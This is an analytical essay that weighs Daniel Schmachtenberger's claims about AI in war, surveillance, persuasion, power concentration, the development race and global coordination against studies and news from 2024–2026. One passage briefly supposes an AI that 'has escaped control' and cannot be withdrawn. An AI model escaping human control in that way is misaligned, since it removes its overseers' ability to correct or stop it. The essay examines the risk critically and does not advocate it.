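In war, Schmachtenberger expects AI to shorten the time between collecting information and killing someone. Armies gather more intelligence than people can sort, and AI can turn it into a list of targets. He also describes networks of drones that share what they see, so that the rest can carry on when an enemy shoots some down. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 is an example of faster targeting. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and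 too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. The speed of the strikes is well supported, but AI's part in the mistake is not. Even if the error came from an old database, a faster pace can leave people less time to notice it, which would be acceleration in Schmachtenberger's sense. If commanders counted the targets struck more carefully than they checked what was there, they were also pursuing a narrow goal.

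Schmachtenberger argues that past dictatorships could open letters and tap telephones but never had enough people to read and listen to everything, so a rebellion could grow unnoticed. AI removes this limit, he says, and can combine messages with satellite images, household sensors and even the reflections of Wi-Fi signals in a room. Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested one part of this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), where they used language models to identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts from what they had written online. In the best case the models identified 68 percent of the users, at a setting where nine in ten identifications were correct. The best older method identified almost nobody. Dissidents who relied on being hard to pick out among millions of users have lost much of that protection. A police force willing to arrest the wrong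 person could still use a method that is wrong one time in ten. The experiment doesn't show whether knowing who the dissidents are is enough to stop a revolt.

On persuasion, Hagens asked whether the owners of AI might use personalized propaganda against environmentalists. Schmachtenberger answered that a single film or law changes little, because the interests it hurts keep pushing back and usually have more money. The outcome depends on which side can push harder for longer. On this view, AI would be dangerous because it makes constant pushing cheap. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how persuasive 19 models were on 707 political issues, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and telling it how to argue increased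 it by as much as 27 percent. Tailoring the message to the individual added very little. The models persuaded best when they packed their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. These results give little support to Hagens's fear of personal targeting and much more to the fear of cheap, unreliable argument. But the participants had agreed to talk with a chatbot about politics. Outside an experiment, a campaign must first get people's attention, and the money Schmachtenberger worries about still helps with that.

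### Who gains power

Schmachtenberger argues that AI, being omni-use, strengthens everyone, including lone attackers, but that it also concentrates power. In the 2024 conversation he describes a common belief among people who build AI that whoever first controls an AGI could switch off rivals' banks and nuclear weapons and would "run everything forever". Each developer says the race is unstoppable and that it should therefore be the one to win. He calls this the strongest case of motivated reasoning he has ever seen, and argues that the leaders of a race are the ones who could propose a binding agreement, since the others know they are likely to lose.

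There is good evidence of concentration. The IEA reported that the largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and expected it to rise by another 75 percent in 2026. Five companies now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production. Thomä and Caldecott warn of monopolies with far more influence over the economy than the "Seven Sisters", the oil companies that once controlled about 85 percent of reserves. However, this spending does not guarantee power, and investors may lose their money.

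There is also good evidence of the opposite. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and the best Chinese ones are only months behind the leading American systems. American startups and large companies are adopting such models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, The Record reported in November 2026 (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). Hackenburg and colleagues found that a small open model trained for persuasion could match a much larger commercial one.

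Both claims can be true if they concern different abilities. Someone with a downloaded model may learn to write malicious software, but can't run a million copies of the model or train its successor without a data centre. The power to do damage could spread while the power to govern or dominate a market becomes concentrated in a few hands. These conditions could lead to the two futures Schmachtenberger fears, catastrophe and dystopia, but he needs separate evidence for each. A company that replaces a commercial model with a free one is evidence that AI is spreading, and it weakens the case for a monopoly. If he counted both that company and the next giant data centre as confirmation that AI makes the distribution of power worse, no observation could count against him. To make the claim testable, he would have to say which abilities he expects to spread, which to concentrate, and how soon.

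## His case against naive techno-optimism and against AI as the rescuer

In a 2023 conversation on The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger calls himself both a techno-optimist and a techno-pessimist. He is pessimistic as long as rival companies and states decide what technology is for, but he thinks it could solve a great many problems if other institutions built it for other purposes. For example, he imagines a Facebook without advertising, which would have had no reason to keep people scrolling and could have helped them understand those they disagree with.

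He thinks people who reject technology are naive too. They may be right about the harm, but they lose to their neighbours, like the people in his story who refused the plough. So their approach, in his words, "chooses to not actually influence the future".

The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024) recommends promoting posts that win approval from people on opposing sides. The social network X already does something similar with Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a post only when raters who usually disagree agree that it is helpful. Like Facebook, X sells advertising, so that business model doesn't rule out such designs. But X applies the rule to corrections and not to its main feed, which is roughly what Schmachtenberger would predict.

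### Who gains and who counts

The Consilience Project argues that optimists such as Hans Rosling and Steven Pinker have picked the measures of progress that improved. These are usually life expectancy, extreme poverty, literacy and deaths in war. The project's main example is the Haber-Bosch process, which turns nitrogen from the air into fertilizer. The project credits the process with largely ending famine and says that almost two fifths of the people now alive would not exist without it, but also lists 33 side effects, including nitrates in drinking water and the loss of thousands of crop varieties. It counts a change as progress only if people look for such effects and deal with them "as far as reasonably possible".

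Some of the effects are on the users. In *Technology is Not Values Neutral*, The Consilience Project uses "technological orthodoxy" for the habit of assuming that a tool has no further effects, or that innovation does more good than harm. The car changed where people shop, work and meet, though nobody designed it to do so. In *Ending Nihilistic Design*, a podcast conversation about the essay, Schmachtenberger's colleague Zak Stein discusses how the bathroom scale changed the meaning of health.

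The critics' own figures need checking as well. The Consilience Project says poverty has hardly fallen in thirty years if the line is $6.85 a day. That is true only of the number of poor people. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report 2024*, about 3.5 billion people live below that line, nearly as many as in 1990, but their share of humanity has fallen from about two thirds to 44 percent. The Consilience Project also plays down the rise in life expectancy because much of it comes from fewer infants dying, but that is itself an important gain.

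The Consilience Project's preferred alternative to industrial farming, regenerative agriculture, also has side effects. It rebuilds the soil with compost, cover crops and crop rotation instead of synthetic chemicals. When Sri Lanka abruptly banned synthetic fertilizer in 2021, its rice harvest fell by about a fifth, and the government began lifting the ban within the year. A slower change might have gone better, but the Consilience Project doesn't explain how regenerative agriculture would feed the two fifths of humanity who, by its account, depend on Haber-Bosch fertilizer.

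None of this refutes the main point, that someone has to subtract the losses from the gains. But if no finite list of measures captures everything that matters, as Schmachtenberger holds, then nobody can total the gains and losses of the last two centuries, and a pessimist can't know that the losses are larger. Schmachtenberger avoids this problem by arguing that once the damage passes certain tipping points, the improvements will stop mattering even to the people who enjoyed them. That argument doesn't need a total, but it depends entirely on how close the tipping points are, and a list of fertilizer's effects doesn't show that.

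### The optimists at their best

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology caused. His examples include heating as a solution to cold and vaccines as a solution to pandemics. He thinks stagnant societies ruin their environment while advanced ones improve theirs, and that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value their technologies create, and the rest goes to everyone else.

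The Nordhaus estimate is a good answer to Schmachtenberger, who talks about externalities almost entirely as harms. A company that invents a better battery may push pollution onto strangers, but it also gives them most of the benefit. However, the estimate doesn't subtract the pollution, so it can't show that strangers benefit overall. Hagens adds that progress has depended on fuels and ores that took ages to form and that people can use only once.

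Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is more careful. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how much they could achieve given that experiments take time, data is scarce and laws slow things down. In biology, he argues, a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of the progress, and talented researchers could make such discoveries perhaps ten times as often. He therefore thinks AI could bring fifty to a hundred years of medical progress in five to ten years, preventing most infectious disease and eliminating most cancer. He also expects better clean energy and carbon removal. But he sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy and peace as it does health.

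Amodei is therefore hardly naive in Schmachtenberger's sense, and the two disagree less than their reputations suggest. Schmachtenberger accepts that AI might cure many cancers, and says that if his daughter were dying of one, he wouldn't want to hear about slowing AI down. He objects that the same advances could make biological weapons available to many more people, and that those weapons might kill the patients AI had cured.

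### Who would build the remedy

Schmachtenberger argues that people who chase opportunities outrun people who study risks, and this applies to AI companies. Those that move fast can later say nobody could have foreseen the harm, while a researcher who concludes that a product can't be made safe has nothing to sell. Limited liability makes this worse, because the corporation pays the fine rather than the people who made the decision.

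His example is a joke from AI safety circles that the fastest way to increase the risk is to found an organization to reduce it. OpenAI began partly out of fear of DeepMind, and some of its staff left over safety concerns to found Anthropic, which then needed investors and products of its own. He goes too far in calling OpenAI a wholly owned subsidiary of Microsoft, which was an investor. The history also contradicts the simple version of his claim, since people who worried about risk did gain power. But they gained it by building the technology they were worried about, so he can still argue that the race had more effect on them than the reverse.

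He expects no more help from AI systems than from their makers. In 2024 he told The Great Simplification that environmental damage will continue until someone restrains the market, and that profit-seeking companies have no reason to build AI for that purpose. But if AI is omni-use, as he says, nobody has to build it for that purpose, because a tax inspector or an environmental lawyer can use the same model as an oil company. He concedes that computation would help people who had already decided to restrain the market. So the obstacle is political, and he hasn't shown that AI makes the politics harder in every case.

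### After the breakthroughs of 2026

Schmachtenberger also doubted that AI would make fundamental breakthroughs. In 2024 he repeated Bill Gates's view that AI speeds up work people already do well but doesn't help where they are stuck. That was reasonable then, but it is now wrong in mathematics. In May 2026 The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results about the hardness of computational problems assume, as computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November.

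A proof is finished once someone has checked it, but Schmachtenberger was mostly thinking of things that people must also build, such as fusion plants. Fusion companies were promising a first plant by 2030, but he argued that the world would pass ecological tipping points before such plants could replace the existing energy supply. Faster science doesn't resolve this objection unless construction speeds up too.

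Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, shows how long the delay can be. The company took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate molecule, which it chose in early 2021. It announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026) that it had begun a Phase 3 trial, the last large test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well, so testing will have taken more than eight years, far longer than discovery took. Amodei anticipated this problem and replied that trials take so long partly because most drugs barely work. A drug with a large effect would need fewer patients and a shorter trial, but rentosertib has not yet been shown to have such an effect.

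Even a breakthrough that arrives in time may add to the old technology instead of replacing it. Schmachtenberger points out that organic food sales and pesticide use both grow every year. He limits his claim to cases where the old technology is still profitable, which excludes most of the horses and mules that Americans replaced with tractors and cars. Americans kept about 25 million of these animals around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960, though no law required the change. Existing coal plants are often still profitable, and Britain closed its last one in 2024 after years of taxing carbon.

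### Pricing everything

Schmachtenberger objects to the idea that AI could track every externality and add it to the price. If several competing groups ran such systems, he argues, they would be back in a multipolar trap, and if one group ran the only system, nobody could check its power. He adds that the list of harms would always be incomplete. The Consilience Project similarly argues that a patient can pass every test and still be unwell, because no set of tests defines health.

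Pricing harms does not require a central AI, however. The European Union has charged power stations and factories for carbon since 2005, and their emissions have fallen by roughly half. It has also begun charging importers of some goods, which reduces the advantage of producing where carbon is free. Pricing only some harms can still be better than the present system, in which most cost nothing. Schmachtenberger's argument is more convincing against a powerful system that maximizes a score than against a law that sets a limit, because a factory below its limit has no reason to sacrifice everything else to go lower. He himself says that optimization is the wrong framework for everything that matters.

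He also exaggerates how far prices are from true costs. His example is PFAS, the long-lasting chemicals in nonstick pans and waterproof clothing. He says the industry earns 30 or 40 billion dollars a year, while removing each year's new pollution would cost 16 trillion and removing existing pollution about 150 trillion. In the same month, *Development in Progress* put the cost of removing just one small subclass of PFAS at seven thousand times the world's yearly output, about five thousand times his larger figure. Neither cleanup estimate is the right price. If cleanup costs more than the damage, the polluter should pay for the damage, and preventing the pollution may be far cheaper than either.

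### Proving safety first

Schmachtenberger wants developers of any technology that might cause irreversible catastrophe to show that it is safe before they release it, rather than leaving others to show that it is harmful. *Development in Progress* adds a procedure called yellow teaming. Red teams look for ways a product can fail, while yellow teams examine how its success would affect everything else, including what people must extract to make it, whom it will empower and how rivals will respond. By his own reasoning, a company that adopts yellow teaming voluntarily will fall behind, so the law would have to require it.

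Medicine already largely works this way. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an American drug regulator, refused to approve thalidomide because the manufacturer hadn't shown that it was safe, which spared the country most of the birth defects seen elsewhere. But the same rule is one reason patients must wait for rentosertib. People with the disease it treats typically live three to five years after diagnosis, so if the drug works, many will have died waiting for the proof. Schmachtenberger could reply that a regulator can withdraw a bad drug but might not be able to withdraw an AI that has escaped control.

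The rule is also hard to apply to AI because an omni-use system, unlike a drug tested against one disease, has no complete list of uses to test. If developers must literally prove it safe, the rule amounts to a ban. Schmachtenberger says he doesn't oppose computation in general, so he needs a standard short of proof. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one candidate, a safety case, which is a written argument from evidence that a model is safe enough for its next use. A safety case would shift the burden as he wants only if someone other than the developer could reject it.

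### Whether the leaders could stop the race

Developers often say that if they stopped, someone worse would win. Suppose a developer assigns a value of 1 to winning, 0.8 to a rival winning, and 0 to catastrophe. If it stays out, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, and the expected value is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If it joins, it has a one-in-four chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided, but the added haste raises the chance of catastrophe to 12 percent. The expected value is 0.88 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8), or about 0.75, so it joins. If it valued a rival's win at 0.95 instead, staying out would be slightly better, at 0.855 against 0.847. The decision depends on how bad the developer thinks its rivals are, and Schmachtenberger suspects that motivated reasoning influences that judgment.

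The history of nuclear weapons only partly fits Schmachtenberger's claim that the leader of an arms race could restrain it but would rather win. In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting nuclear technology under international control. It wanted to keep its own bombs until the controls worked, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first limited their missiles by treaty in 1972, when neither was far ahead. If that pattern holds, the narrow gap between American and Chinese AI may make an agreement easier than a commanding lead would.

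Several leaders of the AI race asked for limits in 2026. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

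This counts against Schmachtenberger's claim that the leaders insist nothing can be done, but less against his claim that they want to win. A leader can support a 90-day delay without giving up its lead if every company has to wait. Meanwhile, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks on November 18, according to Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). If a leader offered to share control of its strongest systems, or to let rivals inspect them, that would be better evidence against him.

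Companies can't bind each other across borders, and governments have agreed on little. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China said in its account of the meeting that AI should remain under human control, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Also in November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). Schmachtenberger's complaint that the world spends heavily on arms races and almost nothing on learning how to end them still seems fair.

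### The third attractor

In the study of complex systems, an attractor is a state towards which a system tends. Schmachtenberger sees two for civilization, catastrophe if nobody controls the dangerous technologies and dystopia if someone gains enough power to control them all. The alternative, which he calls the third attractor, would be a world coordinated well enough to prevent catastrophes, with enough checks and balances to prevent tyranny. He compares it to democracy, which needed the printing press, and thinks AI could help people make decisions together without deciding for them.

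A small part of this already exists. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues had an AI write statements summing up what groups in Britain could agree on. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. But these groups weren't deciding who may build a virus or train a dangerous model, and nobody had to obey the result.

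Schmachtenberger says what the third attractor must achieve but not who would hold which powers. His two requirements also conflict, since a body strong enough to stop any country from building a weapon could misuse that strength. The International Atomic Energy Agency is one possible model for a compromise. It inspects nuclear material in most countries without governing any of them, but it couldn't stop North Korea from leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and testing a bomb. Schmachtenberger might reply that nobody in the Middle Ages could have designed a modern democracy either. That is true, but he also thinks there is very little time to work out a design.

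Near the end of the 2023 conversation, Schmachtenberger admits that he can describe what people need to enact but not how they would do it, and he calls enactment "a real, real tricky thing". When Hagens suggests starting with the people who already have money and power, Schmachtenberger asks whether to give the powerful more wisdom, give the wise more power, or try to spread both among larger groups, but he does not choose.
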